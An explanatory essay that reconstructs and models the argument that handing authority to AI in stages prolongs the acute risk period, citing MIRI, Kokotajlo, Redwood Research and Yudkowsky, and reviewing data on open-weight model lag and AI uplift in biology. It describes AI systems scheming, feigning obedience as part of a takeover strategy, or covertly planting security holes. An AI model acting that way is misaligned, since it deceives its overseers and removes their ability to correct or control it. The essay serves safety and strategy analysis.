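# The argument that gradual handoff to AI prolongs the acute risk period

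## What are staged and one-time handoffs, and what is the acute risk period?

Several plans for surviving the arrival of very capable AI end with people giving AI systems the job of keeping the world safe from other AI. Those systems would watch for rogue AIs that have escaped their developers, terrorists who use AI to build weapons, and states whose arms race is slipping out of their control, and they would have enough power to stop these threats. A company, government or group of governments that believes its AI systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their overseers intend, has to decide how to hand over that authority. A one-time transfer is a single handover of enough authority to end the danger. A staged handoff transfers authority in steps, and the people in charge take each step only after seeing the results of the last.

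The argument against a staged handoff is that while the project works through its steps, everyone else's AI stays dangerous and the world fills with AI systems that each have some power but not enough to keep the peace. This argument rarely appears in full in one text. Its premises come from different writers, who use different terms, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

### The acute risk period

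The acute risk period is the time during which someone could use advanced AI to destroy or permanently disempower humanity and nobody can reliably prevent it. The term goes back at least to a fundraising appeal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a research nonprofit. The period cannot begin until someone can build AI capable of this, and it ends once some authority reliably stops its misuse, even if other problems remain.

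MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that people would need a long "stable period" to work out what they want that future to look like, and that irreversible decisions made under severe time pressure would probably go catastrophically wrong. So the acute risk period has to end first, and MIRI expected that ending it would require technology that only artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work) could supply soon enough.

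The appeal mostly assumes that ending the acute risk period requires an actor able to stop everyone else, but the reasoning is easy to supply. If ten projects can each build an AI that would overpower humanity, the world isn't safe when nine are careful, because the tenth could still build one. Publishing a solution to the alignment problem helps only with those who choose to use it. On this view, the period ends when a stabilizing actor appears, meaning a state, a coalition or an AI system able to stop anyone from causing an AI catastrophe. MIRI thought the first AGI might come from anything from a small startup to a multinational collaboration, but asked that the successful project have tight security, trustworthy command and enough lead time to spend a good part of it on safety. Lead time is the number of months by which the most advanced project is ahead of its nearest rival.

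The related term "pivotal act" refers to what a stabilizing actor does. *Pivotal act*, an entry on the alignment research website Arbital, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, researchers were using the term for events that guarantee a win or make one much more likely. Arbital's definition is deliberately strict, so that people can't stretch the term to cover whatever they are already working on. Curing cancer would not qualify, because it would do nothing to solve the alignment problem. An AI that uploaded fifty human researchers and ran them at ten thousand times normal speed would qualify, even though the researchers might still fail, because they could do decades or centuries of unhurried work while little time passed for the rest of the world.

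For discussing handoff, a narrower sense of the term is more useful, as a single action, usually imagined as done with AI, that ends the acute risk period. Arbital lists a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case. If its monitoring worked, such a government would be a stabilizing actor, but it could have come about through years of treaties, without a single decisive act. Some people want stability to come about this way. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* favors a large change of course by humanity as a whole and objects to relying on one agent-like entity for all of it.

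A pivotal act doesn't have to put an AI in charge. MIRI had in mind limited, task-directed systems that would automate a fairly small set of science and engineering jobs, with people deciding what to do with the products. A state could use such systems as tools and remain the stabilizing actor itself. Alternatively, several states could let AI systems enforce an agreement among them, or an AI could be the stabilizing actor.

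### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

These arrangements differ in what people give up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, distinguished two kinds of handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a rough draft he posted for comment in March 2026. Trust handoff means putting AI systems in a position where they could seize control if they chose to. Decision handoff means letting AI systems make the important decisions, formally or in practice.

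Each has small and large versions. Kokotajlo's small example of a trust handoff is a programmer who has Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write most of a codebase. Anthropic's tests indicate that Claude Code could have planted security holes without the programmer noticing, so the programmer is trusting that it didn't. His large example comes from *AI 2027*, his group's fictional month-by-month scenario. In September 2027, thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 run across the leading company's data centers. Agent-4 is superhuman at coding and hacking, has done much of the work on its own network security, and is now assigned to design and align its successor. It seems obedient, but if it isn't, the company has lost control, and quite plausibly the world has too.

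In the small decision handoff, the same programmer stops choosing file structures, states a high-level goal and accepts whatever the AI suggests unless it is obviously insane. In the large one, set in July 2028 of the same scenario, an army of American superintelligences formally obeys an Oversight Committee. In practice, the army has negotiated and carried out a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart while the committee watched. The committee had stopped objecting because the AI patiently persuaded it each time. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbor should study the vizier.

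He expects humans to hand over trust first and decisions later, possibly much later. AI systems could conceivably make every decision first, while humans monitored them so expertly that the systems could not take over if they tried, but he finds this hard to picture. When he says "handoff" without qualification, he means the large kind, and the argument for a one-time transfer is also about that kind.

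The two kinds of handoff also call for different evidence. To a first approximation, a trust handoff is ruled out by scheming, which is an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend while it appears to comply. An AI that isn't scheming can still be a bad choice to run things. Kokotajlo compares this to a nonprofit board choosing a chief executive. A candidate may be honest and willing to leave at once if fired, but still have an appetite for risk that ruins the organization. In the comments, someone who helped write *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gave a fuller list of requirements. The post uses "deference" for something close to complete decision handoff, at least on safety matters inside an AI company. For that to go well, the commenter wrote, the AI systems must be wise and competent on tasks whose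 results people can hardly check, must really be trying to do what people want on those tasks, and must not be seeking power for themselves. The commenter also thought it could be right to hand off trust even at a serious risk of scheming, if the alternatives were worse. Kokotajlo answered that he had allowed for that case and that they did not disagree much in substance.

Giving an AI world-stabilizing authority means handing off trust almost by definition, because an AI able to stop any state from building a rogue system could presumably also overpower the state that gave it the job. Whether it also means handing off decisions depends on who chooses what the AI stops and how. MIRI's task-directed systems, if strong enough for a pivotal act, would probably involve handing off trust but not decisions. Kokotajlo suspects that real projects will hand off trust too early and decisions too late,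 with a "worst of both worlds" period in between.

One commenter, Onni, did not find the distinction usable and called both concepts slippery. Kokotajlo had said that in an ideal world people might never hand off trust, because AI systems would somehow watch one another. Yet his mildest form of trust handoff, in which diverse models from different companies all monitor each other, sounds very similar. Onni also noted that the working class could expropriate the shareholders tomorrow if it all coordinated, yet nobody describes the shareholders as having handed off trust. If the line is this blurred, one person can say "never hand off trust" and another can call it inevitable without actually disagreeing. Onni also thought it unlikely that anyone would ever make a decision that clearly felt like handing off trust now.

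Kokotajlo's draft already described both kinds as spectra that he treated as binaries for ease of communication. He conceded that the working-class analogy left him somewhat dissatisfied with his terms. He denied that they were unfalsifiable, but he wished they were easier to measure and asked for alternatives. Onni proposed asking how much oversight people keep, how well they design the checks and balances, and how far power is concentrated in one AI rather than spread among many competing ones.

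The objection has some force against the idea of a "one-time" transfer. If nobody notices when AI systems become able to take over, a project cannot schedule that moment, and its official handover may only formalize a change that happened gradually, months earlier. But a project can still choose when to grant authority, for example by ordering that the AI's decisions stand without human approval, or by giving it the credentials to a weapons network. Projects can therefore still choose between one transfer and many, as a choice about when to make those grants.

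### State risk and step risk

How timing affects risk depends on a distinction Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014) between state risk and step risk. State risk accumulates with the time spent in a dangerous condition. In the standard example, which the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* also uses, an asteroid collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 as long as nobody can deflect asteroids. Step risk is the risk of making a transition, however long one waited before it. The usual example is the creation of the first superintelligence, when the danger spikes around the event itself. The EA Forum entry notes that state risk is a reason, other things equal, to leave the dangerous condition soon, whereas step risk is not by itself a reason to hurry or to wait.

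A handoff involves both kinds of risk. Until a stabilizing actor exists, the project and everyone else face exogenous risk, meaning danger from outside the project that is handing over authority. Redwood Research includes here other developers' AI systems becoming misaligned, foreign adversaries, terrorist misuse, an AI-driven collapse in people's ability to tell what is true, and background risks unrelated to AI. These risks continue while the project waits. The transfer itself is a step risk, because if the AI systems are scheming, or are loyal but unwise, giving them power over the whole world may be the catastrophe.

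*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the same trade for the earlier question of when to build superintelligence at all. Delay gives people more time for alignment research and so may shrink the step risk, while state risk goes on piling up. A little arithmetic with invented numbers shows how the two interact in a handoff. Call the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, while a danger lasts, the hazard rate, and suppose that it is a constant 1 percent a month. With a hazard rate *h*, a wait of *T* months and a step risk *s* at the end of the wait, the chance of coming through is

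(1 − *h*)^*T* × (1 − *s*).

Waiting six months leaves a 94 percent chance of reaching the transfer, and waiting two years leaves about 79 percent. If the transfer would carry a 30 percent risk after six months, waiting the extra year and a half improves the overall odds only if it cuts that risk below about 16 percent. If the hazard rate during the wait were ten times lower, cutting the transfer risk below about 29 percent would be enough.

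Bostrom took the distinction to favor patience. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of a chapter of his book, he judged state risks before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI's arrival. That judgment does not apply to the acute risk period, when AI also creates state risk. Someone can therefore agree with him that waiting to build dangerous AI carried little risk, but still think that waiting is very risky once it has been built.

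Staging also makes the two kinds of risk harder to separate. It replaces one large step with several smaller ones, but as long as AI systems are trusted enough to be able to take over and do not yet have the authority to end the danger, they are themselves a hazard.

### How much at a time, and how long in all

Handoffs vary along two dimensions: how much authority passes at each step, and how long the whole process takes. Neither fixes the other.

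Redwood Research describes a range from treating an AI as a worst-case schemer, with every safeguard in place, to full deference, where people rely on it for everything and could not contain it if it turned on them. In between, a project might defer to AI on some tasks and keep others. For instance, people could keep setting strategy until a later generation of AI was good enough at it. Redwood expects such arrangements to be temporary, since human labor could soon become too slow to compete. *The last era of human mistakes* also describes the shift to AI decisions as a spectrum, with outcomes becoming more locked in as people outsource more.

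*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives a formal reason to keep the grants small. It models a principal deciding whether to delegate to an AI agent when she is unsure how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and what problems it can reach and solve. To be willing to delegate every possible decision, she must totally trust the agent's beliefs if their values agree, and if their values differ at all, they must still match almost perfectly. Delegating only within limits requires much less.

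A one-time transfer, however, only has to convey enough authority to end the acute risk period, which may be much less than authority over everything. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes hypothetical AI systems with minimal goals. They would end the acute risk period, by defeating or bargaining with a rogue superintelligence if necessary, and would prevent coups and protect people from superhuman persuasion. Decisions about settling space and other long-run questions would wait. The AI systems might hand decisions back after reaching their goals, so the post advises against dismantling human institutions in the meantime. One reader of the post doubted that keeping the institutions would be enough, because people who only review an AI's proposals gradually lose the ability to produce their own.

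Whether a handoff prolongs the acute risk period depends on how long the whole process takes, including testing. A project that tests its AI systems for two years and then transfers everything in an afternoon has made a one-time handoff, but the acute risk period has lasted the whole two years. A project that took ten steps in ten weeks would have ended it far sooner. A staged handoff can also end the period before its last step, because the period is over once the AI systems have accumulated enough authority to stop everyone. That could happen at the seventh step of ten. The case against staging therefore has to assume that steps slow enough for the project to learn anything from them take long compared with its lead time.

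## How does the argument run?

The argument combines ideas from two sources. The first, from 2017, describes what has to happen before anyone can plan the long-run future. The second, from 2026, raises a concern about AI systems that could already take over but do not yet have enough authority to be very useful. Neither source recommends a one-time transfer, so the full argument is a reconstruction.

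### From a good future back to a minimal AI

MIRI's 2017 appeal worked backwards through eight steps. The first five go from a good long-run future, through the stable period and the end of the acute risk period, to AGI systems that supply the technology for ending it. The sixth is what MIRI called "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities needed for that job. In later writing, that job is called a pivotal act. The last two steps describe the project that would build the system. It has a lead over its rivals, its developers can explain what problem each part of their system is working on, and they chose a design early on that was comparatively easy to align.

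*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* tries to correct two misreadings of this list. Some readers took it for MIRI's own plan, when it described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things went well. Others read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI wanted developers to do the bare minimum of alignment work and then deploy. MIRI wanted as much alignment work as possible. It also wanted as few capabilities as possible, because it expected every added capability to make alignment harder. MIRI thought other paths to a good outcome were less likely but still worth some of the world's resources.

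For a handoff, the chain suggests granting only enough authority to end the acute risk period, all at once, and leaving everything else for later. But it doesn't mention handing over authority in stages, and part of it is an argument against haste. MIRI expected that developers would need a delay of several years to align most kinds of AGI after building them. A project that transfers authority early to save time may be skipping the alignment work that the rest of the chain depends on.

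### The worst of both worlds

Kokotajlo's "worst of both worlds" period falls between a trust handoff made too early and a decision handoff made too late. By "too late" he means that people keep a human in the loop long after that human has started mostly getting in the way. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a period in which superhuman AI systems control their own data centers in practice and have permission to improve themselves, so they could take over the world if they wanted to. At the same time, the world faces many problems and dangers that these systems could handle much better and faster if people put them in charge of more.

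He is not confident about this. His comparison with hiring a chief executive suggests that it could make sense to trust AI systems for a long time without letting them decide. One of the two endings of *AI 2027* contains such a period, and humans stay in control throughout. In the other ending, it is too late to stop the AI systems by about September 2027, but politicians and chief executives keep arguing and giving orders for several more months. The systems obey because obedience is part of their takeover strategy. People living through such a period might not be able to tell which ending they were in.

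In Kokotajlo's ideal world, people would either avoid a trust handoff altogether or hand over trust and decisions at the same time, after gaining strong assurance that this was a good idea. That is close to a one-time transfer, but the assurance must come first, and gaining it takes time. His draft is good support for the claim that the interval between the two handoffs is dangerous. It doesn't show that a project should shorten the interval by transferring decisions sooner, since handing off trust later would also shorten it.

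### Four premises

Getting from these sources to a case against staging takes four premises:

1. Until a stabilizing actor exists, the hazard rate is high.
2. Partial authority lowers the hazard rate only a little, because AI systems can stabilize the world only once their authority passes some threshold.
3. A staged handoff takes substantially longer than a one-time transfer to reach complete authority.
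4. What people learn from the stages does not reduce the step risk by enough to make up for the extra time in danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, makes the bluntest case for a high hazard rate. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, he predicted that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. He argued that if the powerful actors all hold back, that only postpones the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky on much, also thinks of the danger as accruing by the year. In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he doubts that a strong consensus about the danger will form before AI systems pose a "meaningful existential risk per year". Even with a consensus, he sees a good chance that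 the world would respond in a totally unproductive way.

If dangerous AI were widely available for several years and ordinary defenses held, that would be only weak evidence against a high hazard rate. At a rate of 6 percent a year, the chance of getting through three years without a catastrophe is still 84 percent. How fast dangerous capabilities spread, and how close attacks come to succeeding, would be more informative.

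Yudkowsky is also the main source for the threshold, though he was making a slightly different point. "There are no pivotal weak acts", he wrote, meaning that nothing an AI could do is both weak enough to be safe whatever the AI's goals and powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example of a powerful enough act is burning all the GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run AI. He offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required and says he would not advocate it. On his account, a lab that restricts its AI to harmless tasks does nothing to stop Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later.

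Yudkowsky's claim that weak systems won't save anyone is about how capable the AI has to be, so the premise about how much authority it needs does not follow. A project could have an AI strong enough to burn every GPU on Earth and allow it only to repair insecure software. Someone can agree with Yudkowsky and still think that a strong system with limited permissions would help a good deal.

In the earlier example, ten projects could each build an AI able to overpower humanity. If they are equally dangerous and an AI system has the authority to stop nine of them, the hazard rate falls by 90 percent, though the world is still not safe. For partial authority to achieve little, most of the danger has to come from the tenth project. That could well be the case, because the projects that submit to inspection first are likely to be the careful ones. Stopping nine projects is also worth less if new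 ones keep appearing and there are soon forty. The premise that partial authority achieves little needs an argument of this kind, and the observation that one reckless project is enough to end the world does not provide it.

Redwood Research's expectations for what AI systems will do after a handoff give some support to each side. The systems could publish alignment methods for other developers to use, argue for better policy, negotiate with foreign adversaries, and build defenses against biological weapons. None of these jobs requires authority over the whole world, and doing half of one presumably brings some of the benefit. But Redwood also thinks it may sometimes be safer to push capabilities past the level at which anyone can be confident of the AI's alignment, because there may be a threshold, of capability rather than authority, at which the AI can slow other actors down quickly.

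*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* prefers the term "AI defense system" to "pivotal act" because it leaves open what form the defense takes. The aligned AI still has to be capable enough to be useful in such a system, but people could conceivably build the system in pieces and get some protection from each, with the amount depending on the piece. LessWrong's *Handoff* (2026), a reference entry, lists several ways handoffs vary, including who hands over authority, which decisions pass to the AI systems, and how easily people could reverse the handoff. An AI that runs all of one company's affairs and an AI that runs only network defense for a coalition of governments both have partial authority, but there is no reason to expect them to lower the hazard rate equally.

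The threshold premise would be doubtful if giving AI systems limited authority measurably reduced a large part of the danger. For example, governments might let AI systems defend critical networks and then see thefts of AI models, or serious attacks by rogue agents, fall sharply and stay low. If attackers instead moved to targets the AI systems were not authorized to defend, that would support the premise.

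Whether staging takes longer depends on who does the checking between stages. Redwood estimates that AI systems about as capable as top human experts might work more than thirty times as fast as people, while people would need at least a few months to figure out how to make deference safe. Waiting for people to study the results of each stage therefore adds time on a human scale. The stages might be short if trusted AI systems could study the results instead. Redwood hopes for something similar, in which the first AI systems given authority decide whether to defer to more capable successors, after an analysis that people could not complete or even verify in time.

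The premise also fails if a one-time transfer needs as many years of testing beforehand. A staged handoff might also slow everyone down. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* says it is plausible that AI progress would slow within a couple of weeks of a handoff, because aligned systems would consider the pace too dangerous and would be better than people at negotiating a slower one. If partly empowered systems could also negotiate a slowdown, the extra years would be less dangerous than the years before them.

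Yudkowsky argues that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems but still have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level, because nobody would survive a failure there to learn from it. If nobody can rehearse the last transfer, developers may learn little about it from small steps. A project could test this by predicting, before each expansion of authority, how its AI systems would behave. If the predictions stayed accurate as the stakes rose, that would be some evidence that the stages reduce step risk, although scheming systems would also behave well until the last stage.

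Yudkowsky supports three of the four premises but would reject the conclusion. He thinks nobody is close to being able to align an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act, so for him the choice between one transfer and ten hardly arises. He does describe the predicament that the argument addresses, which is that people have a time limit and only one try. He thinks either constraint alone would be an enormous threat to humanity by historical standards.

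### A simple model

The time limit and the single try correspond to the two terms of the earlier survival formula, which is only an illustration and comes from none of these authors. In continuous time, with *h* now counted per year and *T* as the number of years until the AI systems' authority is complete, it becomes

survival = (1 − *s*) × exp(−*hT*).

Suppose that waiting reduces the step risk, so that *s* depends on *T*, and write *s*′(*T*) for its rate of change, which is negative while the risk is falling. The logarithm of survival is ln(1 − *s*(*T*)) − *hT*. Differentiating this with respect to *T* shows that a little more waiting improves the odds as long as

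−*s*′(*T*) / (1 − *s*(*T*)) > *h*.

The left side is the proportional growth rate of the chance of a safe transfer. If that chance is 80 percent and another year of work would add four percentage points, it grows by about 5 percent. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if the hazard rate is below about 5 percent.

Now compare two plans. In the first, the project makes a one-time transfer after one year, with a step risk of 20 percent. In the second, it proceeds in stages and completes the transfer after five years, by which time it has reduced the step risk to 8 percent. The plans break even when

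0.80 × exp(−*h*) = 0.92 × exp(−5*h*),

which gives *h* = ln(0.92/0.80)/4, or about 3.5 percent a year. At 2 percent a year, staging is better, with an 83 percent chance of survival against 78. At 6 percent, the one-time transfer is better, at about 75 percent against 68.

At a hazard rate of 6 percent a year, staging would be the worse choice even if the project learned enough to reduce the step risk to zero. The chance of survival would be 74 percent with a transfer after five years, slightly below the 75 percent for a transfer after one year. Learning can remove at most the original 20 percent step risk, and above a hazard rate of about 5.6 percent a year, waiting four more years adds more risk than that. So the premises aren't independent, because a high enough hazard rate and a long enough delay together imply that the stages teach too little.

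The result also depends on how dangerous an early transfer would be. Someone who thinks an early transfer has a 95 percent chance of ending in disaster, and that five years of work would reduce this to 50 percent, should prefer to wait unless the hazard rate exceeds about 58 percent a year. People who are very pessimistic about alignment therefore have a strong reason to delay, if they believe delay would help.

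The transfer could also happen on a date other than the two in the example. If the step risk fell by the same proportion every year from 20 percent to 8 percent, and the hazard rate were 3.5 percent, a transfer a little under three years in would give a 79 percent chance of survival, compared with 77 percent under either plan.

### What partial authority does to the hazard

So far, the staged plan has faced the full hazard rate until its last step, as the threshold premise requires. Changing only this assumption greatly changes the result.

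If partial authority instead removes the hazard in proportion, the hazard rate falls steadily from *h* to zero over the four extra years and averages half of *h*. The extra exposure then equals two years at the full rate instead of four. If the partly empowered AI systems are themselves dangerous and make those years 50 percent more hazardous, the extra exposure equals six years at the full rate. The break-even rate is about 14 percent divided by the extra exposure, measured in years at the full rate. At 6 percent a year, a one-time transfer gives a 75 percent chance of survival in every case.

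| Hazard during the four extra years | Break-even hazard rate | Survival with staging, at 6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the full rate | 3.5% a year | 68% |
| Falls steadily to zero | 7.0% a year | 77% |
| Is half again as high | 2.3% a year | 60% |

Even with the same step risks and dates, the break-even rate varies by a factor of three. At 6 percent a year, which plan is better depends on how much half of a stabilizing authority would help. Much of the argument therefore depends on the threshold premise, which its sources defend less directly than the other premises.

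A threshold alone does not justify a one-time transfer, either. If the AI systems passed it halfway through the extra period, at the three-year mark, the hazard would stay at the full rate for the first two years of that period and then disappear. The extra exposure would be two years' worth, exactly as in the proportional case, and staging would again be the better choice at 6 percent. Defending a one-time transfer on these numbers requires believing that the threshold lies close to complete authority or that the stages before it are slow.

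Kokotajlo's interval is a harder problem for staging than the table suggests. The example assumes that the project can keep reducing the step risk for five years, which requires that the AI systems be unable to take over during that time. Suppose they become able to after one year, and the 20 percent risk is entirely the risk that they are scheming. The project has then taken on all of that risk by the end of the first year, and withholding decisions for four more years prolongs the outside dangers without reducing it. At a hazard rate of 6 percent a year, the chance of survival is about 59 percent, and this plan does worse than a one-time transfer at any hazard rate above zero. Stages help against scheming only if they come before the trust handoff, or if people can still take power back when they see something wrong. Later stages could still reduce the risk that loyal AI systems will be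 unwise.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, no danger remains once the AI systems have full authority. Redwood is more cautious, giving AI systems with a good start a "pretty high chance", tentatively above 90 percent, of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead of perhaps a month. If the remaining danger were the same under both plans, it would multiply both chances of survival by the same factor and leave the break-even rate unchanged. The rate would change if AI systems that received authority after one year handled it worse than those that received it after five.

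The constant hazard rate is another simplifying assumption. Redwood thinks there might be a substantial delay between the first deference to AI and the first outside risk large enough to be catastrophic, and Yudkowsky's claim that the number of capable actors grows implies a rising rate. If the hazard starts low and rises, time spent in the early stages adds less risk than time spent in the later ones, so a project should try to do most of its learning at the beginning.

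In the model, the step risk also doesn't depend on which plan the project has chosen. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argues that a team planning to shut down everyone else's AI would be under pressure to use its power quickly, before competitors could stop it or defend themselves, and that it would be hard to keep such a team from doing something rash. If this pressure raised the step risk of the one-time transfer from 20 to 28 percent, the two plans would have equal total risk even at a hazard rate of 6 percent.

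Finally, the model counts all catastrophes as equally bad. Extinction gets the same score as permanent rule by an AI that keeps people alive and fairly comfortable, and a disaster in the first year gets the same score as one in the fifth. Most people would want the four extra years, during which a treaty might also succeed or a dangerous rival might fail on its own.

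## How fast do dangerous capabilities spread during a delay?

In the earlier example, the staged plan takes four years longer than the one-time transfer. The case against the staged plan assumes that dangerous AI reaches more people in each of those years. Several groups have measured how quickly capabilities spread from the leading companies to everyone else, and their results mostly support that assumption, but there is much less evidence that harm spreads as quickly.

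### How capabilities get out

A developer can spread a capability by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then download, run and modify this "open-weight" model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can remove such a model's safeguards, and that its developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copies.

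Capabilities also spread without anyone sharing them. As methods and chips improve, a developer with less money can train a model as good as an earlier leading model. Other developers rediscover what the leaders did, sometimes helped by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

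Theft is the fastest way for a capability to spread, because someone who copies a company's weights has the capability the same day. Published estimates of the lag leave theft out, since a thief has no reason to submit the stolen model to a benchmark. A single successful break-in could make those estimates irrelevant for that model.

### How far behind are open models?

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Epoch counted the older leader as not significantly better if the open model beat it in at least 5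 percent of resampled versions of the benchmark data.

That is a lenient test. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap of 8 points suggests a similar lag of nearly seven months, because Epoch has found that the best score rises by about 14 points a year.

Epoch also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more for public ones, and companies with closed models don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests might exaggerate the gap if the outside companies that host open models run them badly.

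For the acute risk period, particular skills matter more than an average over many benchmarks. In July 2026 AISI compared models on cyberattack skills. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded beginners to ones for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before GLM-5.2. In AISI's internal tests of open models from 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

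AISI treats the result from the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also warns that the narrowing may not continue, since two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026 that no open model had yet matched. Later tests support this caution. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels of a test of exploiting browser flaws. CAISI had earlier judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The lag can therefore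 be short on average but longer on the tasks that matter most for a catastrophe.

By December 2026, estimates of how far open models trailed closed ones ranged from about two months to nine. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from the release of the first public closed model with an equal or better score to the release of the open model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. It was still the best open model on December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release. These figures leave out private models, which may have reached the same scores earlier.

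It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they could complete. In its data, that length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reports that the lag could grow to nine months because the United States has made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips and American companies have strengthened their defenses against distillation.

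### How fast does the price fall?

A model that is very expensive to run is less dangerous in the hands of a small group, so price matters as well as release dates. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached each of several performance levels on several benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark and performance level, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of about 50.

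AISI's July tests show why such estimates vary so much. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, a drop by a factor of about 2.5 in four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, cost $0.28 a task, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5, a drop by a factor of about 45 in five months. Extrapolated to a full year, those would be factors of 15 and roughly 9,000, but neither comparison establishes a trend.

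The choice of capability makes a large difference, and so does the starting date, because prices often drop suddenly when a new model arrives. Advertised prices also include profit margins or subsidies that have little to do with the cost of computing. A model with a low price per word may also write far more words to finish a task. For a small group with its own hardware, a better guide may be Epoch's August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best models from a year or less earlier.

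Cheaper computing can also make an old model more capable. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures models by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they complete half the time. Giving GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, a larger computing budget on the tasks it had failed raised that length from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The length for leading models has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress. A model that is safe to publish today could therefore become dangerous as computing gets cheaper, even if nobody changes its weights.

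### What a four-month lag means for a handoff lasting years

Suppose a capability is harmless while only its developer has it, but becomes public after four months and is dangerous from then on. A project that transfers authority one year after the capability appears leaves the world exposed for eight months, while one that takes five years leaves it exposed for 56.

Both plans get the same four months of protection, so the difference between them is still four years. The break-even hazard rate in the previous section's model therefore stays at about 3.5 percent a year, and a lag of nine months wouldn't change it either. The lag starts to favor staging only when it exceeds a year, because the fast project then finishes before the capability spreads. The lag would have to be three years to double the break-even rate to 7 percent. No estimate here is close to that, though Mozilla's and Epoch's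 figures come from a period when companies were free to publish weights, which governments might not always allow.

The lag matters a lot for a handoff that takes months. A project that took ten steps in ten weeks could finish before the public had the capability it started with. If each step took a month, the project would take ten months and probably finish too late, since the longest December estimate of the lag is nine months.

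The public models also keep improving. After five years, anyone could download something like the best model of four months earlier. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 5.7 months, it would grow by a factor of more than 300 over the extra four years. That trend may well break, but the hazard rate is still more likely to rise during a long handoff than to stay constant, which is what the simple model assumes.

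The open-model lag also differs from a project's lead time, because the project's nearest rival may be another closed company only weeks behind. Competition between the two is a separate source of pressure.

### Does access lead to harm?

The number of people who can download a model is a poor guide to how many could use it to kill anyone. There is one large experiment on this in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched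 off.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) did so, which is not a significant difference. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

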